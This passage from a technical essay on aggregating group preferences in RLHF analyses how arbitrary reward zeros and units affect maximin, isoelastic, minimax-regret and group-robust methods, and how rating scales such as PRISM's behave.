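| 15% | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Sharing traits helped when the minority was very small, but MaxMin-RLHF did better when the minority was 15% or 20%. On film reviews, SharedRep-RLHF did better at every minority size tested. With a 1% minority, for example, it scored 0.687, compared with 0.590 for MaxMin-RLHF and 0.808 for a maximin policy trained on the true rewards.

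This criticism is about estimation error, which a developer can reduce by collecting more data from the minority. More data wouldn't determine where each group's zero lies, and neither does sharing traits across groups. Suppose we add 3 to one trait's score for every response. A group with a weight of 0.9 on that trait gains 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 on every response, and a group with a weight of 0.1 gains 0.3. The predicted choices stay the same, but the first group's rewards have risen by 2.4 points relative to the second's.

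In the simulations, the researchers built the true rewards from normalised scores, and so stipulated that their levels were comparable. Nothing guaranteed this for the learned rewards, so part of the gap between 0.687 and 0.808 may come from misaligned zeros rather than scarce data. The experiments don't separate these causes.

Mukherjee and colleagues also state a lemma that would make the zeros irrelevant if it were true. A developer could train a separate policy for each group alone. According to the lemma, the group with the lowest reward under maximin is always the one whose separate policy is most spread out over different responses, as measured by entropy. In the two-group example, group 1's separate policy gives A 88% of the time and group 2's gives B 73% of the time, so group 2's has the higher entropy (0.58 compared with 0.37). But with c = 2, the maximin policy gives group 1 the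 lower average reward, 1.76 compared with 2.12 for group 2.

The lemma fails because adding a constant to a group's rewards can change which group has the lowest reward without changing how spread out any group's policy is. The paper's estimate of how much data the method needs relies on this lemma. A developer who used spread to decide who is worst off would give priority to groups whose members are indifferent, inconsistent or divided.

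### Between the sum and the minimum

The formula by Park and colleagues, described earlier, combines terms of the form exp(α r_i), one for each person, and moves from the plain average towards the minimum as α falls below 0. Adding 4 to Ben's rewards reversed its choice, and we can now see why. If we add a_i to one person's rewards, that person's term becomes

exp(α(r_i + a_i)) = exp(α a_i) · exp(α r_i).

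The shift multiplies the term by exp(α a_i), which is exactly what a weight would do.

| α | Weight after adding 1 | Weight after adding 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain average) | 1 | 1 |
| −0.1 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| −1 | 0.37 | 0.018 |
| −5 | 0.0067 | 0.000000002 |

With α = −1, adding 4 to Ben's rewards divides his weight by 55. The closer the rule is to maximin, the more the arbitrary zero matters. A developer who claims to weight everyone equally under such a rule is also claiming to know where everyone's zero should be.

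The problem is worse when each prompt has its own zero. MaxMin-RLHF averages a group's rewards over the whole policy before it compares groups, so the separate shifts combine into one. Park and colleagues apply their formula to the rewards for each response and average afterwards, so each prompt's zero becomes a separate weight. Suppose Ana's zeros make her rewards 4 points too high on poems and 4 points too low on medical questions. With α = −1, her weight is then 1/55 on poems and 55 on medical questions, and no one could detect this from her choices.

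Park and colleagues support the formula with six axioms, one of which requires that reward levels be comparable across people. This axiom counts a transfer of reward from a better-off person to a worse-off one as an improvement, so we can apply it only if we know who is better off. It conflicts with the translation independence axiom, which their appendix defines with a constant that can differ from person to person. Only the plain average satisfies that version, and such transfers leave the average unchanged.

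When they train for one person, their method subtracts that person's reward under a reference policy, so it makes no difference where that person's zero is set. When they train for everyone, the method applies the formula first and then subtracts the reference policy's combined reward. If the rewards are known exactly, this subtracts the same number from every policy's score, so adding 4 to Ben's rewards still reverses the choice. Subtracting each person's reference reward before applying the formula would cancel the shift, because everyone's reward would then be zero at the reference policy.

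Park and colleagues make an explicit assumption about levels in one other result. They consider annotators who report a probability for each response instead of choosing one, and show that combining these probabilities can be equivalent to combining rewards. Under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options, a person's probability for a response is proportional to the exponential of its reward. The logarithm of the probability is then the reward minus log Σ exp(r_i), a constant that depends on the person, where the sum runs over the responses.

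The paper assumes that everyone's rewards have the same lower bound, and its proof concludes that the personal constants are equal, which doesn't follow. In the original two-group example, the lowest reward is 0 for both groups, but the constants are log(e² + 1) = 2.13 for group 1 and log(1 + e) = 1.31 for group 2. If we shift the rewards to make the constants equal, group 1's weight relative to group 2's becomes 2.3 times as large under the formula with α = −1. Adopting a common lower bound means assuming that everyone's worst response is equally bad, but the proof needs a different assumption that is harder to interpret.

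Taking the minimum of reported probabilities can also give one dishonest annotator a lot of power over the result. In an example by Park and colleagues, one annotator gives the first of two answers a probability of 60%, and everyone else gives it 20%. The lowest reported probabilities for the two answers are 20% and 40%, which become 1/3 and 2/3 after rescaling to add up to one. If the first annotator instead claims to favour the first answer by 87% to 13%, the lowest probabilities are 20% and 13%, which rescale to 60% and 40%. This matches that annotator's true opinion, however many people disagree. Park and colleagues propose charging annotators for the effect of their reports on others, to remove the incentive to exaggerate.

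### Isoelastic rules

A different family of rules raises each group's average reward to a power. If v_m is the average reward of group m under a policy and there are M groups, the policy's score is

( (1/M) · Σ v_m^α )^(1/α).

With α = 1 this is the plain average, and as α goes to minus infinity it becomes the minimum. At α = 0 the geometric mean replaces the formula and ranks policies by the product of the groups' rewards. Economists call these rules isoelastic. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) base their framework on these rules. It trains one policy on the preferences of several parties, each a person or a group of stakeholders. They mention an earlier use by Bakker and colleagues, who in 2022 fine-tuned language models with isoelastic rules to find consensus among people with different preferences.

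These rules require positive rewards, but learned rewards can be negative. In the 2026 version of their paper, Zhong and colleagues therefore model every party's reward as a weighted sum of features plus a constant C₀, which is the same for all parties and large enough to make every reward positive. They acknowledge that C₀ cancels out of every comparison, that changing it can change which policy is best, and that their guarantees hold only for the chosen value.

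In the two-group example, the choice of constant can matter as much as the choice of rule. The table shows the best probability of A after we add the same constant to all the original rewards.

| Constant added for both groups | Plain average | Isoelastic, α = −1 | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 41% | 33% |
| 1 | 100% | 54% | 33% |
| 2 | 100% | 66% | 33% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 33% |

Adding a large constant to every group's reward brings the ratios between them closer to 1, so the isoelastic rule behaves more like the average. A developer who chose α = −1 to protect the worse-off group would lose that protection by adding 5 to every reward.

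Maximin depends on the difference between the groups' zeros, so the constant has no effect as long as it is the same for both groups. To set the zeros, the framework relies on the same assumption as the proofs for MaxMin-RLHF, that a response whose features are all 0 is worth the same to everyone. Recoding a feature can shift the groups' zeros by different amounts, so the warning about C₀ covers only part of the problem.

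The same gap affects one of their arguments for recording who made each choice. They use the earlier example of a population whose halves rank A, B and C in opposite orders and both value B at 0.5. Maximin can find this compromise only if the developer fits the halves separately. However, if we add more than 0.5 to all of one half's rewards and the policy has to pick a single response, maximin picks the other half's favourite instead of B. The zero points of the two halves' rewards therefore also have to agree to within half the gap between each half's highest and lowest rewards.

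Zhong and colleagues guard against limited data by judging each policy under the least favourable rewards that are still plausible given the comparisons. This works for estimation error because the range of plausible rewards narrows as the data grow. The method can't handle unknown zeros, because the comparisons put no limit on how low a group's zero might be. Every policy's worst case would then be infinitely bad, leaving no way to choose between them.

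## How can a comparable zero be set for each group?

Choices between responses do not determine each group's zero, so a developer who wants to use maximin must set the zeros some other way. One option is to pick an anchor, something assigned the same value for every group. Choosing an anchor amounts to claiming that the groups are equally well off in a particular situation.

In the two-group example, group 1 values response A at 2 and B at 0, while group 2 values A at 0 and B at 1. Four anchors need no new data from annotators:

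| What has the same value for both groups | Group 1's rewards for A and B | Group 2's rewards for A and B | Probability of A under maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average under a reference policy that produces A and B equally often | 1 and −1 | −0.5 and 0.5 | 50% |
| Each group's worst response | 2 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 33% |
| Each group's best response | 0 and −2 | −1 and 0 | 67% |
| Both the worst and the best response | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 50% |

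All four rows fit the same preferences between A and B. The last row also changes the unit, because it sets the distance from worst to best at 1 for both groups.

### The average under the reference policy

With the zero at the reference policy, maximin selects the policy that maximizes the smallest gain of any group. If the new probability of A is p, group 1 gains 2p − 1 and group 2 gains 0.5 − p. One of these is negative unless p is 0.5, so maximin returns the reference policy.

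The same thing happens wherever the reference policy starts. Suppose earlier training has pushed the probability of A to 90%, which suits group 1. A developer who then applies maximin to protect group 2 will get 90% again, because under this anchor the two groups count as equally well off at that point and any move towards B counts as a loss to group 1. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations* (Mo, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar weakness in a statistical method that measures every group's results against one common baseline. The method's solution tends towards that baseline, so the method works well only if the baseline was reasonable.

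The policy can move if some response is good for both groups. Suppose the reference policy very rarely produces a response C, which group 1 values at 1.5 and group 2 at 0.8. Both prefer C to an even mix of A and B. Without a penalty for leaving the reference policy, maximin would produce C 88% of the time and B 12%. This is a sensible way to share improvements if the developer wants nobody to lose from further training. But the mix still depends on the units. If group 2's members were twice as consistent, it would be 95% C and 5% A.

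Researchers who combine several reward models have faced the same problem with arbitrary zeros. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) fitted several models to the same comparisons and, in one version, trained a policy on the lowest of their scores so that it couldn't exploit one model's mistakes. But each model has its own zero for each prompt, so the lowest score might simply come from the model with the lowest zero. They therefore added a small penalty on (r(x, y) + r(x, y′))², which pushes the two rewards in each comparison towards an average of 0.

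Centring is easy to justify there because all the models estimate the same annotators' preferences and none of them represents people who are worse off. If each model represents a different group, the same penalty treats every group as equally satisfied with the average sampled response. When the reference policy generates the samples, this is the same as using the reference-policy anchor.

### The worst and best responses

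Scaling each group's rewards from 0 to 1 gives A a probability of 50%, and the result doesn't depend on how consistent either group is. But the scaling requires a strong assumption about levels, including that both groups' favourite responses are equally good. Suppose group 2 reads the answers in a language that the model writes badly, so that even its favourite response is barely usable, while group 1's favourite is excellent. Both favourites still score 1, so the scaled rewards don't show the kind of disadvantage that maximin is supposed to correct.

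A common limit on the size of rewards is a weaker requirement and doesn't set a zero. Park and colleagues assume that everyone's rewards lie between −R_max and R_max. With R_max = 3, group 2's rewards could still be 0 and 1, or 2 and 3, and the maximin policy differs between the two cases.

### Minimising the largest regret

A developer can compare the groups' losses instead of their reward levels. A group's regret under a policy is the average reward it would get from its best policy minus the average reward it gets from this one. Group 1's best policy always produces A, so its regret is 2 − 2p. Group 2's best policy always produces B, so its regret is 1 − (1 − p) = p. The larger of the two regrets is smallest when they are equal, at p = 2/3.

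Adding a constant c to all of group 2's rewards leaves its regret at p, because regret is the difference between two of the group's own rewards and c cancels. The probability of A is therefore 2/3 whatever the shift. Minimax regret still needs a common unit, as the sum does, because setting 2 − 2p equal to p assumes that a point of reward is worth the same in both groups. If group 2's members were twice as consistent, their regret would double to 2p and the probability of A would fall to 1/2.

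Minimising the largest regret gives the same answer as the row of the table with the zero at each group's best response, because the arithmetic is identical. But a developer who uses this rule doesn't have to claim that the groups would be equally well off if each got its favourite. The developer can say instead that the choice should depend on how much each group gives up for the others. A group then gets no extra priority for having a poor best available response, just as on the 0–1 scale.

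The usual penalty for straying from the reference policy fits neatly into this approach. Let π_g be the policy that training for group g alone would produce. If we measure regret on the penalised objective, a little algebra shows that group g's regret under a policy π is exactly

λ · KL(π ‖ π_g).

So the developer needs only a separately trained policy for each group, not the groups' rewards. The developer then looks for the policy whose largest divergence from these policies is as small as possible. With λ = 1 and an even reference policy, π_1 produces A 88% of the time and π_2 produces it 27% of the time. The policy that minimises the larger divergence produces A 60% of the time and gives both groups a regret of 0.25.

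Regret depends on which responses are available. Suppose the policy has to pick a single response, either A or B. Group 1 prefers A by two points and group 2 prefers B by one, so A has the smaller maximum regret. Now add a response D that group 2 values at 4 and group 1 at −10. Group 2's regret is now 4 under A and 3 under B, while group 1's regret is still 2 under B. The largest regret is 4 for A, 3 for B and 12 for D, so minimizing the largest regret now selects B, even though nobody would seriously propose D. A group can thus gain influence by wanting something that others could never accept.

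### The worst group's training loss

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) also avoids the zeros, but it compares groups by their training loss rather than by how well off they are. It adapts direct preference optimisation to minimise the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. This loss depends only on differences in reward, so shifting a group's zero has no effect. (The method's abbreviation, GRPO, is also used for group relative policy optimisation, an unrelated reinforcement-learning method.)

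Suppose a developer applies this to one shared policy in the two-group example. Let d be the policy's implicit reward for A minus its implicit reward for B. Raising d above 0 increases group 2's loss, and lowering it below 0 increases group 1's. The larger of the two losses is smallest at d = 0, where each group's loss is log 2 ≈ 0.69. The developer therefore ends up with the reference policy, as with the reference-policy anchor.

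When groups agree about which response is better, the loss can mistake noise for disadvantage. Suppose one group picks A over B 95% of the time and another picks it 70% of the time. Even a perfect prediction leaves the first group with a loss of

−0.95 · log 0.95 − 0.05 · log 0.05 = 0.20,

and the second with 0.61. The second group has the higher loss at every positive d, so the developer ends up with the value that suits it exactly, d = 0.85. With an even reference policy and λ = 1, the policy then produces A 70% of the time, although both groups usually prefer A and one of them almost always does.

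The group at 70% might consist of careless annotators or of people who barely care. It might also contain a lasting 30% minority who prefer B, and those people would be badly served. The loss is 0.61 in every case, and giving the group more weight can't reduce it further.

Ramesh and colleagues' algorithm doesn't correct for this. At each step it draws a comparison from one group, multiplies that group's weight by the exponential of the loss times a step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. A further factor compensates for drawing small groups less often. The weight then determines how strongly the comparison changes the policy. Suppose both groups are already at their minimum losses and the step size is 0.01. The ratio of the second group's weight to the first's grows by an average factor of exp(0.01 × 0.41) per step, so after 1,000 steps the second group's weight is about 62 times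 as large. The ratio keeps growing even though further training can't lower the second group's loss.

The damage depends on whether the groups have to share a policy. Ramesh and colleagues put the group's name in the prompt, so the model can answer each group differently. They prove that giving each named group its own best policy also maximises the worst-off group's penalised reward. With a flexible enough model and enough training, the groups don't compete, and the weights only affect how quickly each one's policy improves. A limited model might still neglect the consistent group. The method also doesn't produce a single policy for users whose group is unknown.

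Their main experiment with real opinions couldn't reveal the problem. They trained Gemma-2B, a small open model, on survey questions answered in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, they labelled a country's most popular answer as the winner and a random other answer as the loser. An answer with 51% support was therefore labelled the same way as one with 99%, and no country's data contained disagreement about a given pair. The algorithm gave more weight to the two countries whose answers the model initially predicted worst, and it improved the worst country's loss and accuracy compared with standard training. In this experiment, the loss tracked what the developers wanted to fix, because the differences came from how well the model knew each country's views.

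Mo and colleagues identify the general problem: when one group has a much higher unavoidable loss than the others, minimising the worst group's loss can reduce to fitting that group alone. Their remedy is to subtract each group's lowest attainable loss first,

minimise over θ: max over g of [L_g(θ) − min over β of L_g(β)],

where L_g(θ) is group g's average loss with model parameters θ. In the example with 95% and 70%, both groups' excess losses are 0.06 at d = 1.65, and the policy produces A 84% of the time. The excess measures how much worse the shared model fits a group than a model of its own would. It removes the noise that no model could predict, but a developer has to estimate the lowest attainable loss, and with little data that is easy to get wrong. A large network can memorise a small group's few comparisons and reach a loss close to 0, which would make the group look badly served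 by any shared model. Measuring losses on comparisons that the developer kept out of training would reduce this error.

Fitting a group's choices well doesn't guarantee good responses for its members. A group's regret is the gap in true reward between its best option and the option the trained model ranks first. In a simulation with known rewards, Ramesh and colleagues also report the largest regret across groups, which their method reduced too. The true rewards of real annotators are unknown, so a developer would have to assume a common unit to compare regret across groups.

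### A refusal, or a judgement that both responses are bad

To compare levels, a developer can collect new data about a common reference point. A fixed refusal such as "I can't help with that" is a simple candidate. Annotators compare it with other responses in the usual way, and the developer sets its reward to 0 for everyone, as Aouad and colleagues do for the outside option in their model.

Suppose group 1 finds the refusal as good as B. If group 2 finds it as good as A, the groups' rewards are the original ones and maximin gives A a probability of 33%. If group 2 instead prefers A to the refusal 73% of the time, its rewards for A and B become 1 and 2, and the probability of A rises to 67%. Yet group 2 may enjoy A no more in the second case than in the first. Perhaps its members find refusals insulting, which raises their rewards for all other responses and so lowers their priority. A refusal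 is an even less plausible zero when the request is for a poison recipe, because some people prefer a refusal to any other response.

Instead of a particular response, annotators can judge whether a response is good enough. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, train a reward model on data in which annotators choose one of the responses shown or reject them all. If rejecting has a reward of 0, the probability that an annotator rejects both y and y′ is

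1 / (1 + exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))).

A reward is now positive when the response is better than the annotator's standard for that prompt, and negative when it is worse. Adding a constant to both rewards is no longer harmless, because it would change how often the annotator rejects the responses. The unit still comes from assuming that the errors have a spread of 1.

Rejections would settle the two-group example if both groups had the same standard. Suppose group 1 rejects A and B together 11% of the time, which fits its original rewards of 2 and 0. The constant c for group 2 then follows from how often its members reject the same pair:

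| Group 2 rejects both | Constant c | Group 2's rewards for A and B | Probability of A under maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | −1 | −1 and 0 | 0% |
| 21% | 0 | 0 and 1 | 33% |
| 9% | 1 | 1 and 2 | 67% |
| 4% | 2 | 2 and 3 | 100% |

However, group 2 may reject more responses because its members are more demanding, not because the responses serve them worse. If they raise their standard by one point, the probability of A falls by a third, even though their experience of A and B hasn't changed. They would also benefit from rejecting responses they find acceptable. Survey researchers try to correct for differing standards with anchoring vignettes, which are descriptions of fictional cases that everyone rates.

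Even if annotators answer honestly, cleaning the data can shift or remove the zero. Rho and Lee warn against rebalancing the data so that rejections are as common as other choices, since this adds a constant to the fitted rewards. If a developer discarded half of group 2's rejections, the group's fitted rewards would rise by log 2 = 0.69, and in the second row of the table the probability of A would rise from 33% to 56%. Rho and Lee also note that the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset let annotators mark that neither response was valid, but its creators removed those cases before training.

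Rho and Lee tested their reward model on simulated annotators, who judged film reviews by a sentiment classifier's score plus random noise. The new zero helped the system decide when to withhold an answer. When the system took the best of 32 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, its reward model wrongly rated 210 of the selected responses acceptable. Stricter thresholds and sampling in two batches of 16 reduced this to 63. But every simulated annotator had the same standard, so the experiment doesn't show whether real people mean the same thing by "acceptable".

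Votes from real users exist, though only for ranking models. Chatbot Arena lets people vote that two answers are tied because both are bad, and Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, use these votes in a system that predicts how well each of 130 language models will do on a given prompt. They imagine a "bad" model with a score of 0, and their formula for the probability of a "both bad" vote has the same form as Rho and Lee's. They conclude that a model's score then reflects its absolute quality as well as its quality relative to other models. They fit one standard to all voters, so a developer comparing groups would have to fit the scores separately for each group and then argue that the groups use "bad" in the same way.

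### What health economists use as zero

Health economists have a more natural candidate for a common zero, being dead, but they still disagree about it. They ask people to choose between descriptions of health, such as those in the EQ-5D questionnaire, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. Webb, O'Dwyer and colleagues (2018), in *Proceedings of Patient Reported Outcome Measures (PROMs) Conference Birmingham 2018*, explain that the values fitted to these choices lie on a latent scale, and that converting them to a scale where being dead is 0 and full health is 1 requires additional information. They got this information by asking 516 people to rate the best state, the worst state and being dead on a visual scale.

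Health services need a zero that means being dead because they multiply the value of a health state by the time spent in it, and so weigh longer lives against healthier ones. *A Norwegian 15D value algorithm* defends this anchor because it produces a ratio scale with a clearly defined zero. But *Use of the visual analogue scale for health state valuation*, a review of studies that use visual scales, reports the argument that neither measuring health nor comparing costs and benefits strictly requires 0 to mean dead. Those studies most often used the worst and best imaginable health as end points. *Happy with Your Capabilities?* also values states from the worst to the best that its questionnaires describe, and acknowledges that where being dead would lie on that scale is unclear.

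Being dead is the same condition for everyone, unlike getting one's worst response, but people disagree about how it compares with severe illness. *How is the most severe health state being valued* found that 67% and 74% of two samples in Singapore, each of about 1,000 people, considered the most severe state in a questionnaire worse than being dead. An Irish study, *Euthanasia, religiosity and the valuation of health states*, found that attitudes and beliefs play a significant part in where people place states relative to the anchors, and recommends care in applying one country's values to another. If a group's religion leads its members to rate almost any life above death, their values for severe illness will be high, and they would look well off under maximin however much they suffer.

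A single answer can move the whole scale. *Enhancing Patient Participation in Co-Productive Decision-Making With Personal Value Sets* calculates values for individual patients from their own weights on different health problems and one question about whether they would rather be dead than in the worst state of health. The worst state gets a value of −0.43 if the patient very strongly prefers being dead, and 0 if the patient is indifferent. By the same formula, it gets 0.23 if the patient very strongly prefers the worst state. Patients who give these different answers could still rank every state of health in the same order.

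The way researchers ask also affects the values people give. In time trade-off interviews, people say how many years in full health would be as good as a longer period in a worse state. *Influenced from the start* found that the starting number of years shifted the values of all the states relative to death and full health, but barely changed the order of the states or the relative distances between them. It found no way to correct the values afterwards.

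A developer who collects "acceptable" or "both bad" judgements could check for this by randomly varying the instructions. Suppose one version asks whether a response is "good enough to send to a customer". If people then reject more responses but their preferences between responses stay the same, the wording has moved the zero. If rejections rise more in one group than in another, the wording has also changed which group maximin favours.

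## Do numerical ratings make rewards comparable?

A developer can ask annotators to score each response, say from 0 to 100, instead of choosing between responses. Whether the scores are comparable across people and prompts depends on how people turn their opinions into numbers. Taken at face value, scores would supply both the zero and the unit that choices leave out. If Ana gave a response 80 and Ben gave it 40, she would like it more than he does, and a rise from 40 to 60 would be the same gain for anyone. Scores would also put different prompts on one scale, since Ana can score a medical answer above a poem without ever comparing the two.

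### Scale use as a function

Person i's scale use is the function h_i that turns their utility u_i for a response into a score h_i(u_i). Scores also vary from one occasion to the next, but we can ignore that for now. We can safely assume only that h_i is increasing, so a person gives a higher score to a response they like better.

In the earlier example, Ana's utilities were 5 under X and 2 under Y, and Ben's were 0 and 2. Suppose Ana's score is always 50 + 10u, which gives X 100 and Y 70. The result then depends on Ben's scale use:

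| Ben's score | Ben's scores for X and Y | Average for X and Y | Lowest for X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 + 10u | 50 and 70 | 75 and 70 | 50 and 70 |
| 50 + 20u | 50 and 90 | 75 and 80 | 50 and 70 |
| 80 + 10u | 80 and 100 | 90 and 85 | 80 and 70 |

Ben's utilities are the same in every row. In the second row he spreads his scores out more, and the higher average switches from X to Y. In the third he is more generous, and maximin switches from Y to X. These are the same two problems that learned rewards had, and the invariance classes carry over:

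| Assumption about scale use | Class of the utilities | Is the average meaningful? | Is maximin meaningful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person has their own increasing function | independent monotone | no | no |
| Each person's function is a straight line, a_i + b_i u | independent affine | no | no |
| Straight lines with the same slope | unit comparable | yes | no |
| Everyone has the same unknown increasing function | level comparable | no | yes |
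| Everyone has the same straight line | fully comparable | yes | yes |

The fourth row describes a case that had no counterpart for choices. If everyone uses the scale in the same way, an 80 from Ana means the same as an 80 from Ben, so we can tell who is worse off. We still can't average their ratings, because the step from 40 to 60 may be worth more or less than the step from 60 to 80.

### Severe, generous, extreme and middling raters

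If each person's scale use follows a straight line with intercept a_i and slope b_i, then a_i is lower for severe raters than for generous ones. The slope b_i is larger for extreme raters, who use the whole scale, than for middling raters, who stay near the centre. The simplest way to look for these patterns is to compare people's average scores and the ranges they use.

Another method is to regress one rater's scores on another's. *StereoTales* (2026) did this to compare language models' ratings of how harmful stereotypes are with people's. Google's Gemini and Gemma models had negative intercepts and slopes near or above 1, so they mostly rated stereotypes as less harmful than people did. OpenAI's models had large positive intercepts and slopes below 1, so they rated the milder stereotypes as more harmful than people did. Individual people's ratings were noisier than the models' and were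 more often at the top of the scale.

Test designers use a more elaborate method, the many-facet Rasch model. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to ratings of summaries on a five-point scale. The log-odds that a rater gives a summary a score of c + 1 instead of c are

θ − ρ − δ − τ_c,

where θ is the quality of the summary, ρ the rater's severity, δ the difficulty of scoring well on the aspect being rated, and τ_c the difficulty of the step from c to c + 1. If a rater has odds of 3 to 1 of giving a 4 instead of a 3, a rater whose severity is one point higher has odds of only 1.1 to 1.

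The formula gives each summary one quality for all raters. It therefore treats a reader who finds every summary less useful than other people do as severe, even if their scores describe their experience perfectly. This is reasonable when there is a correct score, as in marking an exam. When scores express how satisfied people are, however, it assumes without argument that consistently low scores reflect severity rather than lower satisfaction. The formula also has no separate multiplier for each rater, so it doesn't distinguish raters who use the ends of the scale from those who stay near the middle.

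The scale's zero is arbitrary too, since adding 1 to every quality and every severity leaves the predictions unchanged. *Rating the Raters* (2026) fixes the zero by fitting a hate speech scale to human judgements and then placing language models on it. Every model had a lower severity than the median person, which on this scale means it flagged content more readily. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compares essay markers using pooled human marks as the zero, and reports that other choices change where the zero lies but not its other conclusions about severity.

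### How people scored chatbots

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, most of whom chatted with some of 21 language models. These participants rated each response by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The researchers recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, which participants didn't see, and gave no guidelines on what counts as a good response. They acknowledge that such scores are harder to compare between people than rankings are.

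The scores cluster at 1 and 100, the ends of the scale, and at 50, where the slider starts. Some people presumably gave 100 to responses they liked by different amounts because the scale went no higher.

In 40 cases, at least two people happened to rate the same response to the same prompt. The highest and lowest scores in each case were 35.4 points apart on average. Three people asked "Does God exist?", received the answer "yes", and scored it 71, 17 and 17. They may have disagreed about the answer. Deep disagreement seems less likely to explain the scores eight people gave "Hello! How can I assist you today?", which ranged from 21 to 100.

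When one person scored two or three identical responses to a prompt, the gap between the scores averaged only 5.8 points, with a median of 1. Moment-to-moment variation in one person's scoring therefore seems too small to explain a 35-point gap between people. But 5.8 probably understates how much a person's scores vary between occasions, because people mostly saw the identical responses together. Ghafouri and colleagues found larger gaps in the same dataset, but they selected only large ones, so their results don't show how large that variation usually is.

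### Subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread

The usual correction is to standardise each person's scores. If μ_i is the average of person i's scores and σ_i their standard deviation, a score r becomes

z = (r − μ_i) / σ_i.

*MCIQA-2K* (2026), a collection of ratings of artificially coloured images, does this for every rater before averaging. If h_i is a straight line, a_i and b_i cancel, and z equals the person's standardised utility. Standardising therefore fully corrects for differences in scale use, provided everyone's utilities have the same average and spread over the responses they rated.

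Standardising each person's ratings fails when people rate different responses. Suppose Ana and Ben use the scale identically, but Ana sees good responses and scores them 60, 70 and 80, while Ben sees bad ones and scores them 20, 30 and 40. Both standard deviations are 10, so Ana's 60 becomes −1 and Ben's 40 becomes +1, which ranks the worse response higher. In PRISM, people wrote their own prompts, so they rarely rated the same responses.

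It also fails when some people really are less satisfied. Kirk and colleagues imagine an optimist and a pessimist whose scores differ across all their conversations. The pessimist may just use the slider differently, in which case standardising helps. But the pessimist may also come from a community that all the models serve badly, and standardising would then erase the evidence. Kirk and colleagues conclude that their data can't separate these explanations. (Anchoring vignettes are one attempt to do so.)

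Raw and standardised scores ranked the 21 models in the same order, so the choice between them hardly mattered for comparing models. The orders probably matched because the software picked up to four models at random for each opening prompt, which spread generous and severe raters evenly over the models. The choice does matter to a developer who wants to know which group is worst off, because standardising gives every person an average score of 0 and so removes the differences in level that maximin needs.

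Kirk and colleagues tested how much welfare people lose when others choose the model for them, measuring welfare by average score. They point out that this assumes everyone uses the scale in the same way. The results were similar when they instead measured welfare by how often people picked a model as their favourite, which doesn't depend on how they use the scale.

Standardising can do harm because each person gives too few scores. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, quote John Langford, programme chair of a large machine-learning conference in 2012, who found that normalising reviewers' scores was "significantly harmful". If a person gives six scores with a standard deviation of 25 points, their average has a standard error of about 10 points. One remedy is to pull each person's average towards the population average, as some choice models do. If people's true averages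 vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best estimate for the person with six scores is about halfway between their own average and the overall one.

*PEBS* (2026) applies this kind of shrinkage to the scores of 1,394 people in PRISM, on top of a pooled reward model. Shrinkage reduces statistical error, but an estimate of someone's average score still reflects both how they use the scale and how satisfied they are.

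### Steps of unequal size

The corrections so far assume that every step on a rating scale is the same size. Many researchers use a Likert scale, which has a few numbered points, usually from 1 to 5. The step from 1 to 2 may mean more to a person than the step from 2 to 3. In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) criticise the standard practice of averaging such ratings to compare text-writing systems. They cite a survey of 38 papers that used Likert scales, of which 31 treated the steps as equal and only one gave a reason. Standardising the ratings doesn't fix this, because it stretches and shifts the whole scale without changing the relative size of its steps.

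Even when the steps on a Likert scale are equal, average ratings can be misleading because annotators have to round. Suppose utility runs from 0 to 5 and an annotator always rounds up. One system always produces stories worth 2.9, which get a 3. Half of another system's stories are worth 2.1 and get a 3, and the other half are worth 3.1 and get a 4. The second system has the lower average utility, 2.6, but the higher average rating, 3.5. Rounding can reverse the order only when the true averages are less than one point apart, but Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note that new systems are often only slightly better than old ones.

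They tested the practice on stories written by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Based on the model sizes and earlier research, they expected annotators to have five preferences. Average ratings on a five-point scale showed two of these, and ranked human stories below those of the largest model. When annotators instead estimated how likely they were to prefer one source to another, all five appeared. The test depends on the expected preferences being the true ones. Averaging probabilities also counts a percentage point the same for everyone, the drawback described for pooled models.

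They add that a common scale isn't enough to justify averaging ratings across people, because one annotator may score everything between 0 and 10 and another between 90 and 100. They cite a proof by Craig Boutilier that averaging is justified if everyone agrees on the best and worst outcomes and gives them the same two numbers. A translation task can come close to this by showing annotators a correct and an incorrect translation, but a story-writing task can't, because nobody can supply a story that everyone agrees is the best.

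*ReasonEdit* (2026) uses one of several ways to avoid assuming equal steps. It replaces each score from 1 to 5 with its percentile among that annotator's own scores. Suppose Ana gives a 4 to 20% of responses and a 5 to 10%. Her 4s lie between the 70th and 90th percentiles, so each counts as 80. If Ben gives a 5 to half of his responses, his 5s count as 75, less than her 4s. Applying any increasing h_i to a person's scores leaves these percentiles unchanged. But each percentile is in effect that person's Borda score for the response, so the averages depend on which responses each person saw.

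*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains reward models on graded comparisons and estimates where one grade ends and the next begins. It fits one set of boundaries to all the data, so it allows for unevenly spaced boundaries but not for people who place them differently.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) asks annotators how much money they would pay, a measure with equal steps by definition. Annotators reported that this made each judgement take 6–10% longer. Training on the amounts gave a mean squared error 56% lower than training on choices alone. However, a dollar is worth different amounts to different people, and the paper concedes that combining amounts from several people may normalise them improperly.

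### Can a relabelled scale reverse an average?

Economists have had a sharper version of this argument about happiness surveys. In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) argue that answers such as "very happy" and "not too happy" almost never establish which of two groups is happier on average. They stressed in slides from 2015 that the problem remains even if everyone uses the scale the same way.

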